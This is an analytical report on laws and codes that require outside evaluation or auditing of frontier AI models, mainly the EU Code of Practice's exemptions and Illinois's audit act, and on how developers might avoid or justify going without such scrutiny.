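# Mandatory independent evaluation of AI models and the grounds for exemption

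## What an outside evaluation is, and how a developer can be excused from one

An external evaluation is a test of an AI model by people outside the company that built it. The testers look for dangerous capabilities (such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks), harmful tendencies and weak safeguards. Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, at first allowed such tests by agreement. Some legislators now want to make these tests, or some other outside check, compulsory. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code through which companies can show that they meet the EU's AI Act. It commits its signatories to outside evaluation, with listed exemptions. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit of the largest developers, while California leaves the choice to the company.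 The rules differ on what outsiders examine, when a developer may go without them, whether it must give a reason, and who judges that reason.

### One model, shortly before release

Suppose a company has signed the Code, plans to release a new model in a month or two, and brings in an outside team. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post that the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, published before it changed its name in February 2025, describes such work in stages. The team begins with automated tests. It asks the model sets of questions in a field of concern, such as chemistry or biology, and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by specialists. It also connects the model to software tools and has it look for a hidden "flag" on a target computer, a common exercise in computer security. The automated tests take a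 few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.

If the model does much better than its predecessors in a worrying field, specialists follow the automated tests with tests by hand. They lead the model step by step through a criminal scenario, or give it a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far it gets. This takes another week or two. A large jump in ability calls for more testing, possibly including a trial that compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. This can take several weeks. The institute described these stages as an ideal that it was still working towards.

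The team cannot do much of this through the public product. When the model refuses a question, a tester who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether it could have answered. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists what the Code expects evaluators to have, as appropriate to the risk. They may need a version of the model with few safeguards, its written-out reasoning, and the numerical signals inside it, so far as security permits. They may also need documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions the model runs under), information on the training data, and the results of earlier tests. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release, along with enough computing power, staff and engineering help. Twenty business days, or four weeks, is about enough for the institute's first two stages and leaves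 little time for the last.

The company reads the findings first and may act on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, then receives a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards. The public usually gets a summary, often in the "system card" that a developer publishes with a model. None of these readers gets a certificate of safety. The British institute thought the science was too young for that, and a clean result means only that the testers did not find the danger they were looking for with the access and time they had.

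### Testing a model and auditing a company

People use several terms for outside scrutiny inconsistently. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for assessment, evaluation, auditing and verification by outsiders. The distinctions matter in a statute because a company can meet a requirement for one of these without having done another.

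A developer might publish a safety framework, a plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. In it, the developer might promise that staff will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and that a committee will review the results before release. In an external evaluation, outside biologists would question the model themselves.

Verification is narrower. Brundage and colleagues define it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and give the example of the amount of computing power used in training. An outsider could confirm that figure from the company's logs without prompting the model.

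An audit is a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that the company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor might check that an AI developer's staff ran a promised test and that a committee met. If they did, the developer passes, even though everyone who tested the model works for the developer. It might pass even if the test was too easy, unless the standard specifies how good the test must be.

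In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. They might spend months sitting in on the committee and reading its papers, and learn a lot about how the company makes decisions, but still leave the testing of the model to the staff. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would place evaluators inside frontier laboratories in this way.

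Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer may be able to pass its yearly audit without any third party having evaluated its models, though no auditor has yet had to decide the point. The audit covers compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" with each new model. A developer seems able to comply by truthfully reporting that none were involved.

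Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" in a more demanding sense. An audit, for them, combines verification with evaluation of the company's systems and practices, and requires deep access to non-public information. They grade audits by four levels of assurance. The lowest level already matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. A reader therefore learns little from the word "audit" in a law without knowing what the auditor may examine and against which standard.

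### Why outsiders, and why developers resist

The basic case for outside evaluation is that a developer otherwise sets and marks its own test. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, makes this comparison and adds that EU law already requires outside checks of syringes and boilers. Brundage and colleagues identify two problems with leaving evaluation to the developer. First, it may be unable to foresee every risk of its own system, especially when a close-knit team has talked itself out of its doubts. Second, it has a reason to look less hard because it wants to release the model it is judging, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Government testers have found problems before release, which is some evidence for the first point, though the developers might have caught some or all of these on their own. An evaluator who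 sees several companies can also compare them and pass on what works, which no internal team can do.

Developers object to the cost, the delay, the risk to secrecy and the competence of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, concede that costs rise with the assurance sought and that a careful company can lose ground if its rivals do not bear them too. Several weeks of testing is a long time for a company racing to release. Evaluators may need to see trade secrets, or details that would help an attacker. They also may not be very good. CDT notes that tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know remain notoriously difficult to build, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. This weakens the comparison with boilers, whose inspectors work from settled standards. The industry's stated position is to use outside assessment selectively, more than to refuse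 it. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the developers' association supports such assessment "where appropriate", which leaves open who decides.

### The ways out of a duty

A developer can avoid outside scrutiny without breaking any rule. The ways of doing so differ in who makes the decision and who has to prove what.

The duty does not apply to developers below a size threshold set by the legislature, and they do not have to justify going without an evaluation. In Illinois, the audit duty covers developers that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue test, and the AI Office can designate smaller models as well. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS)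 in Washington, cites estimates from May 2026 that put three models above the higher threshold and around fifteen between the two. An authority that says a company has crossed the threshold would ordinarily have to prove it, but the company holds the computing records and may be the only party that knows.

Under a listed exemption, the duty to have an outside evaluation applies by default, and the developer is excused only if it meets a ground already written into the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two grounds in the EU Code: the model is comparably safe to one already accepted, or the company could not secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The developer first judges whether a ground applies and must support that judgement, which the AI Office can dispute.

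Under a comply-or-explain rule, the developer decides for itself whether to follow the norm, and may depart from it on any ground as long as it states that ground. Whether it must also persuade anyone depends on the rule's wording.

With a waiver, an authority decides whether to excuse the developer, normally before the developer acts. Kodama and Chen note that the AI Act's safety requirements apply to every company above the EU's compute threshold with a model on the European market, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The company has to justify the waiver, and the requirements still apply if the office does not answer.

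If a duty lapses at a deadline, silence instead frees the developer from it. A legislature could give an evaluator or agency a fixed number of days, after which the developer may release its model even if nobody has finished testing it or decided that it is fit for release. The developer need only show that it handed over the model and the documents on time, and the evaluator has to finish or obtain an extension. The Code's twenty business days are a recommended minimum period of access for evaluators, and the end of that period does not release the company from any duty.

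Finally, a company can decline to join a voluntary scheme. If the scheme is purely voluntary, the company does not have to prove anything. The EU Code is only partly voluntary. Meta did not sign it, and Kodama and Chen point out that a company in Meta's position must still demonstrate, by other adequate means, that it meets the AI Act. The Commission expects such a company to explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that does not sign therefore avoids the specific commitment to use outside evaluators but has more to explain.

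### Comply or explain

Comply or explain is best known from corporate governance, where codes of conduct for listed companies have used it since the early 1990s. The rule-maker sets a norm that should suit most companies, and each company must either follow it or say that it has not and give its reason. A departure breaches the rule only if the company does not explain it. This flexibility is useful because the people who write a code cannot foresee every case, and a company with an unusual problem can solve it openly. The approach works only if somebody reads the reasons and can react to a bad one. In corporate governance that is mainly the shareholders, and for AI models it could be a regulator, customers, insurers or the press.

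It matters a great deal whether the reason for an exemption must meet set conditions or need only be stated. The Illinois act has a rule of each kind, though neither excuses a company from the audit. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish "a justification for that modification" within 30 days, and the provision sets no test for that justification. The company can fail only by writing nothing, or by writing something false, since the act separately forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may redact part of a published document only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and must describe its justification as far as those concerns allow. A developer that gives an honest reason still breaches this rule if the redaction wasn't necessary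 for one of those purposes.

If a developer skips outside testing and explains that testing would have delayed the launch, it satisfies a bare duty to explain. But that reason fits neither of the grounds in the EU Code, so a signatory that gave it would have admitted a failure to comply. A weaker rule requires a developer to disclose whether it used outside testing, but not to explain why it didn't. CSIS reports that the final texts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make outside auditing optional and require developers only to disclose whether they used it.

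### The main instruments in December 2026

Several measures often cited in this debate place no obligations on developers yet. Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of November 2026, notes that the congressional bills with independent audits or pre-release evaluations have not become law; the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are law, but they concern auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 starts work on standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors.

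The dates for Illinois below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and those for California and New York from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and six companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its timetable comes from Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (3 December).

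| Instrument | What outsiders examine | Who must comply | Way out | Is a reason owed? | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The model | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk (large-scale risk specific to the most capable models) | Model similarly safe or safer than an accepted one; no qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts | Yes, in the Model Report, and it must fit a listed ground | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
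| EU AI Act, for non-signatories | No outside check prescribed; the developer must evaluate the model | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, or with a model that the AI Office designates | Adequate alternative means; waiver from the AI Office | Yes, and the Commission assesses it | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the act's duties on safety frameworks and transparency | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Falling below the threshold | No reason lifts the duty | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
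| California SB 53 | Nothing compulsory | Same thresholds, for the duty to disclose | Developer's choice | No, only disclosure of outsiders' involvement | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing compulsory | Same thresholds, for the duty to disclose | Developer's choice | No, only disclosure of outsiders' involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Model safety, through an external auditor | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, by their own agreement | Not joining | No | Signed September 2026; auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
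| CAISI agreements | The model, before release | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, by their own agreement | Not agreeing | No | In place by June 2026, per CSIS |

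## The case for outside evaluation by default, with listed exemptions and written reasons

On this view, a developer should have outsiders evaluate a frontier model before release unless it can show in writing that a listed exemption applies. The EU Code of Practice works this way. The arrangement is partly a compromise between supporters of mandatory and voluntary testing. The argument for it on the merits starts with the shortage of evaluators.

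### How a duty might produce the evaluators it needs

While the Code was being drafted, developers objected that too few organisations could do the evaluations. The objection is reasonable but somewhat circular. An organisation that tests whether models can help with biological weapons needs biologists, engineers and secure computers, and must pay for them before it wins its first contract. If developers decide model by model whether to use outside evaluators, the organisation cannot know whether it will ever get a contract. Few such organisations therefore form, and developers can then cite the shortage as a reason not to require outside evaluation.

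To break this circle, Soder and Oueslati (2025) proposed in interface's position statement, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, that the Code require third-party assessment by default and excuse a developer only if it could find no qualified assessor in a four-week search. The default would give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market, and the exemption would allow for how few there were in 2025. They did not expect the requirement to build the market alone, so they also asked the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which would give developers partners they could trust with confidential details. They also wanted the EU and its member states to fund the market through grants and competitions, and to consider building up government testing bodies.

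An exemption for developers who cannot find a qualified outside evaluator narrows as the field grows. While hardly anyone can test a model for large-scale manipulation, a developer can truthfully report that it searched and found no one. Once several teams can run that test, the same report becomes hard to believe, so the requirement becomes stricter without anyone amending it. A rule with no exemption would be simpler, but when evaluators are scarce, it would either hold back models for a reason unrelated to their safety or push developers to hire whoever was available. A weak evaluation may be worse than an openly acknowledged lack of one, because people will mistake it for a real test.

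The written reason is meant to distinguish a developer that searched properly from one that never looked. It commits the company, around the time of release, to facts that somebody can check, such as when it published its call for evaluators, who answered and why it appointed nobody. A regulator that receives reports from several developers can also compare them. If one company reports that no biosecurity evaluator was free in the spring, but a competitor appointed two in April, the regulator can ask the first company why it found none. The list of grounds excludes cost and lost time because any company racing its competitors could claim them.

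Soder and Oueslati predict that a duty to undergo evaluation would increase the supply of evaluators, and they support this mainly with a precedent. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo outside scrutiny every year, even though the technology is sensitive and the field of assessors is young. The precedent is only partly apt, because that scrutiny is an audit of whether a platform complies with the act, and an accountancy firm can do much of it. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires specialists whom accountancy firms do not usually employ. Soder and Oueslati also cite an estimate that AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030, but that market is far broader than tests of frontier models, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many teams could do them.

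They also answer the complaint that testing holds back innovation. Most European companies will build products on other companies' models. A car maker can insist that its suppliers certify their parts, but a start-up that builds on a large developer's model has to accept the developer's terms. Without an independent check of the original model, each of these small firms carries the legal and reputational risk of a model it cannot examine. An outside assessment costs little compared with the millions or billions a developer spends on training. This is a good argument for testing the model once, at the developer, but it works only if the small firms can see the results, and under the Code they may not.

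The case for this duty depends on how hard the exemption is to use. If a developer can arrange for its search for an evaluator to fail, evaluators cannot count on having customers. The duty would then no longer increase the supply of evaluators, which was the main argument for it.

### What a signatory has to do

The duty is in Appendix 3.5 of the final Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. For each systemic risk, a signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model in addition to running its own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also add any others that it identifies.

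Under the similarity exemption, the company compares the new model with an earlier one that counts as acceptably safe. It may skip the outside evaluation of a risk if the new model opens no materially different route to harm, does not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks, and differs in no other way likely to raise that risk. For example, if a model were much better than its predecessor at finding software flaws but no better at biology, its developer would need outside evaluators for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

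The failed-search exemption applies if the company could not appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it had identified. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days, which matches the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati proposed. The recommended period for the evaluation itself is also 20 business days, so a company that completes the search before starting the evaluation needs eight weeks before release, plus time to agree a contract and set up access. To release on 1 September, it would have to publish its call by early July, when it might still be training the model.

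A qualified evaluator must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models, secure ways of handling information, and no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the company. An evaluator who needs confidential information must also agree to protect it. Secrecy is not a listed ground for exemption, but a company could use this last condition to the same effect by writing a confidentiality agreement that few evaluators would sign, then reporting that nobody qualified had come forward. The company also decides what fee to offer and how much notice to give. The Code obliges it to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, but sets no minimum terms for the offer. If the AI Office noticed an offer that evaluators would obviously refuse, it could object, because signatories accept that everyone should read the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess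 and reduce systemic risks.

A company that searches for an outside evaluator and fails to find one must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable, and it may release the model only if it decides that the risk is. Signatories generally sort each risk into tiers according to what a model can do, and they must leave a safety margin for mistakes, such as a test that fails to bring out the model's full ability. Suppose a company's own tests put a model just below the tier at which it would need stronger safeguards against misuse in biology. If an outside team had found the same, the company might accept that thin margin. Without an outside team, it may have to treat the model as if it had reached the tier, and add safeguards, restrict access or wait.

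In principle this gives the company a motive to search properly. But the Code does not specify how much wider the margin has to be, so a company can write that it considered the uncertainty and reached the same conclusion. The AI Office would have to re-examine the whole risk assessment to show otherwise.

The similarity exemption and the failed-search exemption also differ after release. Signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt from this access requirement too, but models released after a failed search are not, so the failed-search exemption mostly delays outside testing. Testing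 after release comes too late, however, if the model's weights are already available for download or if a serious misuse needs only a few days of access.

Measure 7.4 requires a company that used no outside evaluator to justify in its Model Report how it met the conditions for an exemption. If it used at least one, the report must explain the choice based on the required qualifications and include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

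There seems to be a gap between these two provisions. The duty to evaluate applies to each risk separately, but the duty to justify an omission, read literally, applies only when no outside evaluator took part at all. A company could hire an evaluator for cyberattacks, fail to find one for biological weapons, and explain only why it chose the first. Measure 7.3 closes the gap for the similarity exemption by requiring a justification whenever a company relies on it, but the Code has no matching rule for the failed-search exemption. Reading the Code in light of its purpose would probably require a justification there too, since the duty to give reasons would achieve little if hiring one evaluator removed it for every other risk, but the text would be better if it required this expressly.

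### How the exemption changed in drafting

Independent experts wrote the Code for the Commission in four versions over nine months. They reversed the default once and then restored it.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) had no exemptions. Signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. But "sufficient" left much open to interpretation, and the measure above it called for outside assessment only "as appropriate". The drafters had plainly not settled the matter, since they asked readers when such an assessment might be "counterproductive or unnecessary" and how to allow for the immaturity of the industry.

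The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in December 2024, would have required outside assessment of a given risk only if a signatory could not provide enough evidence that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to make the assessment itself. A signatory with a capable safety team could therefore avoid the duty by concluding, on its own evidence, that its model was no riskier than others. If the duty did apply and a "good faith effort" found no assessor, the signatory could rely on its own tests and justify the lack of outside assessment in its Model Report.

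The drafters said they made this change in response to feedback. Some respondents had asked for stricter requirements than those in the first draft, and others wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary. Developers feared that the measure would become a way of approving models before release. The drafters answered that the Model Report was due only at deployment, and that a company could reject an assessor's recommendations if it recorded the disagreement. The final Code does not separately require companies to record disagreement. It requires a signatory to describe whether and how the evaluators' input informed its decision to go ahead, which leaves more room for vagueness.

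The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) made outside assessment the default again for every systemic risk that the signatory identified. It exempted models that were similarly safe to an accepted one or "safely derived" from one, and it set out criteria for similarity. It also replaced good faith with "best efforts" to find an assessor, for example through a public call of at least two weeks. A company whose search failed had to consider the additional risk and uncertainty. To address the complaint that the market for assessors was young, the draft delayed the duty until 2 November 2025. Its summary of commitments is looser, granting the exemption when a model "can be deemed sufficiently safe", which the developer would decide.

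Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI and data research body, welcomed the change because it made it "harder for providers to self-exclude" from outside assessment. She also thought that the Code's safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft. The texts support both judgements. The third draft was easier to enforce than the second because it tied the developer's conclusion to criteria others could apply. Compared with the first draft, it added exemptions but also specified what the duty required, so whether it was weaker on this point depends on how the AI Office would have interpreted "sufficient".

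The final text of July 2025 kept the default. It dropped the separate exemption for safely derived models and the delay until November, and it doubled the length of the suggested public call. Other changes favoured developers. The third draft would have had outsiders make "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but under Appendix 3.5 they do only the evaluations, and the company alone draws the conclusion about risk. "Best efforts" became "early search efforts". The exemption now applies when a company fails to "appoint" an evaluator, rather than when it fails to "identify" an assessor. A company that knows of three suitable teams has identified them, but it may still fail to appoint any if all three are busy or reject its terms. The new wording suits a market in which the good teams are heavily booked better than the old wording did, and it makes the terms of the company's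 offer more important.

### Who reads the justification

The main reader is the AI Office. A signatory must give the office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, without redactions except those that national security law requires. The office therefore sees the company's full justification, but the company does not need the office's approval or have to wait for a reply.

The AI Office may receive the justification only after the model is released. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim report immediately. The interim report must explain why the company judged the risks acceptable and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, but it need not include the justification under Measure 7.4. For up to three weeks, the office could therefore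 know that a company had released a model without outside evaluation but not know why.

The public may never see a company's reason for having no outside evaluator. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must outline the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but it need not include that reason. Signatories need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe. Evaluators control the publication of their own findings, so outsiders can learn about a test if the evaluator publishes, but only the company and the AI Office are in a position to report that no test took place.

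This weakens Soder and Oueslati's argument for the approach. The start-up that wanted independent information about the model it builds on has no right to see the report, and competitors and journalists cannot point out that a qualified team was available after all. In corporate governance, many readers with money at stake examine such reasons, whereas the EU Code provides only one reader and depends on how well that reader assesses them. Confidentiality does have benefits, because a company can be franker in a private report and a public account of which dangers nobody has checked could interest an attacker.

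In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but wrote that more were needed. They backed a proposal to enlarge the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and urged the Commission to bring its recruitment closer to the British institute's, with higher pay and quicker decisions. They also wrote that nobody in the office had the job of following developments at the frontier. This matters for exemptions because an official who does not know which evaluators are active cannot easily tell whether a search for one was serious.

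The workload depends on how many models the rules cover. The chairs wrote the chapter for 5 to 15 companies and warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon cover hundreds of models. CSIS cited estimates from May 2026 of about eighteen models in all, which suggests that this had not yet happened. An office can read eighteen justifications closely, but if it received several hundred, it would have to take most of them on trust unless the Commission raised the threshold or found another way to narrow the group, as the chairs recommended.

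### What the Commission can do about a bad reason

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can require a developer to supply documents and information, which would include its correspondence with the evaluators it says it approached. If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access. It can call on a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

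The Commission's power to evaluate models makes the failed-search exemption harder to abuse. If a company reports that it could find nobody to test its model for a particular risk, the Commission can send someone. A developer that knows this has less to gain from a half-hearted search, since it may end up with evaluators it did not choose and a regulator who already doubts its account. This deterrent is weaker if qualified evaluators really are scarce, because the Commission will have trouble finding them too.

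The fines are less closely tied to the exemptions, because the act does not punish a breach of the Code as such. A signatory that skipped outside evaluation without a valid ground would break its commitment and lose the easy way to show that it complies with the act. To fine it for the omission, the Commission would have to find a breach of the act itself, probably of the duty to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The company could answer that its internal tests satisfied that duty. A false or misleading answer to a formal request for information is easier to punish, because the act makes it a separate offence. The penalties therefore deter false reasons for an exemption more directly than weak ones. The Commission does take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

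By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, which is little time to establish what counts as an early search or how much a company must allow for uncertainty.

### Companies outside the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but it does not require anyone outside the company to do this. The recital that explains the article mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The Code's drafters thought their conditions for outside assessment were consistent with this recital, while industry groups argued that the Act left outside assessment optional.

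The same article also requires companies outside the Code to justify their approach by showing that they have other adequate means of compliance. Until the EU has agreed technical standards, the Code remains the "default and straightforward means" of showing compliance, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by a Dutch organisation for responsible AI.

The reasons a company must give for omitting outside evaluation depend on whether it signed the Code. A signatory must show either that its model was similar enough or that its search for evaluators failed. A company that did not sign may offer any argument, including that its own staff test better than any outsider could, but it must defend its whole approach to systemic risk and has no list of grounds that the Commission is sure to accept. The Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with the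 Code's, which would reveal a lack of outside evaluation. It is uncertain whether the Commission could treat that lack alone as a failure to comply. If it could not, a developer that dislikes the two listed grounds can avoid them by not signing.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the act and the Code risked slowing AI development in Europe, and mentioned requirements that might expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which it supported, and objected to the rest of the Code, particularly its copyright provisions. The partial signature makes no difference to outside evaluation, because Appendix 3.5 is part of the safety and security chapter.

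In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the act. He was right about the wording on outside evaluation, since Article 55 doesn't specify who does the testing, but a code that only repeated the article would not have told developers how to comply with it. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025. Chinese developers whose models exceed the threshold and are on the European market are in the same position as Meta.

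## The case for a duty that no stated reason can lift

A developer that has signed the EU Code can skip outside evaluation if its reason fits a short list. The argument against any such list is that a company with a model ready for release will always find a reason that fits. On this view, the law should set size limits in advance, and every developer above them should comply, whatever reason it gives for an exemption. Illinois has enacted a duty of this kind, and a bill in the United States Congress would create a stronger one. However, neither clearly requires outsiders to test a model, so although no reason can lift these duties, they differ from the one in the Code.

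### Why distrust a company's reasons

A developer might report that it searched for a biosecurity evaluator and found none. Its staff knew what a month's delay would cost the company when they set the terms of the search. Even without lying, they will tend to describe the search as thorough if it was neither clearly thorough nor clearly hurried, and an official who reads their account weeks later will have little evidence to challenge it.

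A size limit is harder to get around because it does not depend on any particular release. Last year's revenue stays the same however urgent next month's launch is, and an outsider can check it against the company's accounts. Company law already treats financial audits this way. A listed company cannot skip its yearly audit on the grounds that its books have changed little since last year or that no accountant was available.

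Supporters of compulsory audits usually talk more about accountability in general than about exemptions. The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker, when he signed the Illinois act, warned against letting "a handful of actors" escape accountability while ordinary people bore the costs. Joseph Miller, who founded PauseAI UK, a group that wants AI development to slow down, thinks developers probably won't take strong enough measures "without the government stepping in" (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

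The argument gives good grounds for not letting a developer judge its own excuse. It doesn't rule out every exemption, since an independent authority could review the developer's reason and grant a waiver. Supporters of an absolute duty usually reply that such an authority may have too few staff to contradict a large company, or may face political pressure to agree with it, and that each waiver makes the next harder to refuse.

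A duty without exemptions must also be feasible for every covered developer. Firms that can audit a company are easier to find than teams that can test a model, which may be why the American measures call for audits and assessments without exemptions, while the EU Code calls for tests and allows exemptions.

### Who owes an audit in Illinois, and what it covers

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, follows the template of the California and New York laws and adds an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company can't stay below the audit duty's limits of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue by training in stages or splitting itself in two, because the limits count later fine-tuning and affiliates' revenue. A developer that first crosses the revenue limit in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029,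 and the audit duty would apply 90 days later, at about the start of April.

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act. From 1 January 2028, that section requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. The section also requires a report with each new model and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

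The auditor must say in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with all of this. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority, and recommends improvements. If the developer materially departed from a requirement, the auditor must explain the departure "and its rationale". A company in Illinois can therefore still give reasons, and the public may read them, but the act doesn't make a good reason a defence.

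The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. Illinois does not license auditors, so the developer chooses one and pays it. A developer that disliked a strict report could hire a different auditor the following year.

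Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may forbid copying or even note-taking. The access clause mentions materials but not staff or computer systems, so an auditor who wanted to interview engineers or query the model would have to argue that the general wording allows it.

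Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. If those officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still make the redactions that the act permits. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a failure therefore can't count on reading the original, although the developer has to keep it. The act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. It requires the developer to retain an auditor every year, but the duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the duty to have it audited. An auditor who arrived in January 2028 would have only days of compliance to examine.

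### What happens to a developer that refuses

A developer that has no audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same penalties apply if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or fails to report a serious incident. Only the attorney general can sue. The act gives no one the power to stop a release because an audit was bad or missing.

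A $3 million penalty is at most 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any developer that owes the audit, and much less for the largest. A company that disliked audits could pay it every year without explaining why, which would be easier than writing the justification the EU requires. It probably wouldn't, because a state lawsuit for refusing a safety audit would be embarrassing and customers would hear of it. But then the company would be complying to protect its reputation, much as it would under a rule that only required disclosure.

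Federal rules can replace the Illinois duties, but only on narrow conditions. The state's emergency management agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a developer can then declare that it will follow that text instead. The text must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, and its incident reporting must be equivalent or stricter. A developer that makes the declaration and then fails to meet the federal standard violates the Illinois act. The clause therefore spares developers a duplicate audit but does not let them avoid audits altogether. Outside evaluation under the EU Code does not count, because only federal rules can qualify. The White House Accord would probably not qualify either, since it is voluntary and the designated text must require audits.

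### A strict audit of a promise that the developer wrote

The Illinois audit measures a developer largely against the developer's own framework. The act specifies which subjects the framework must cover, but not how much the developer must promise on any of them. For instance, a developer could write that it uses outside testers when it considers this useful, and could then apparently pass its audit without having used any.

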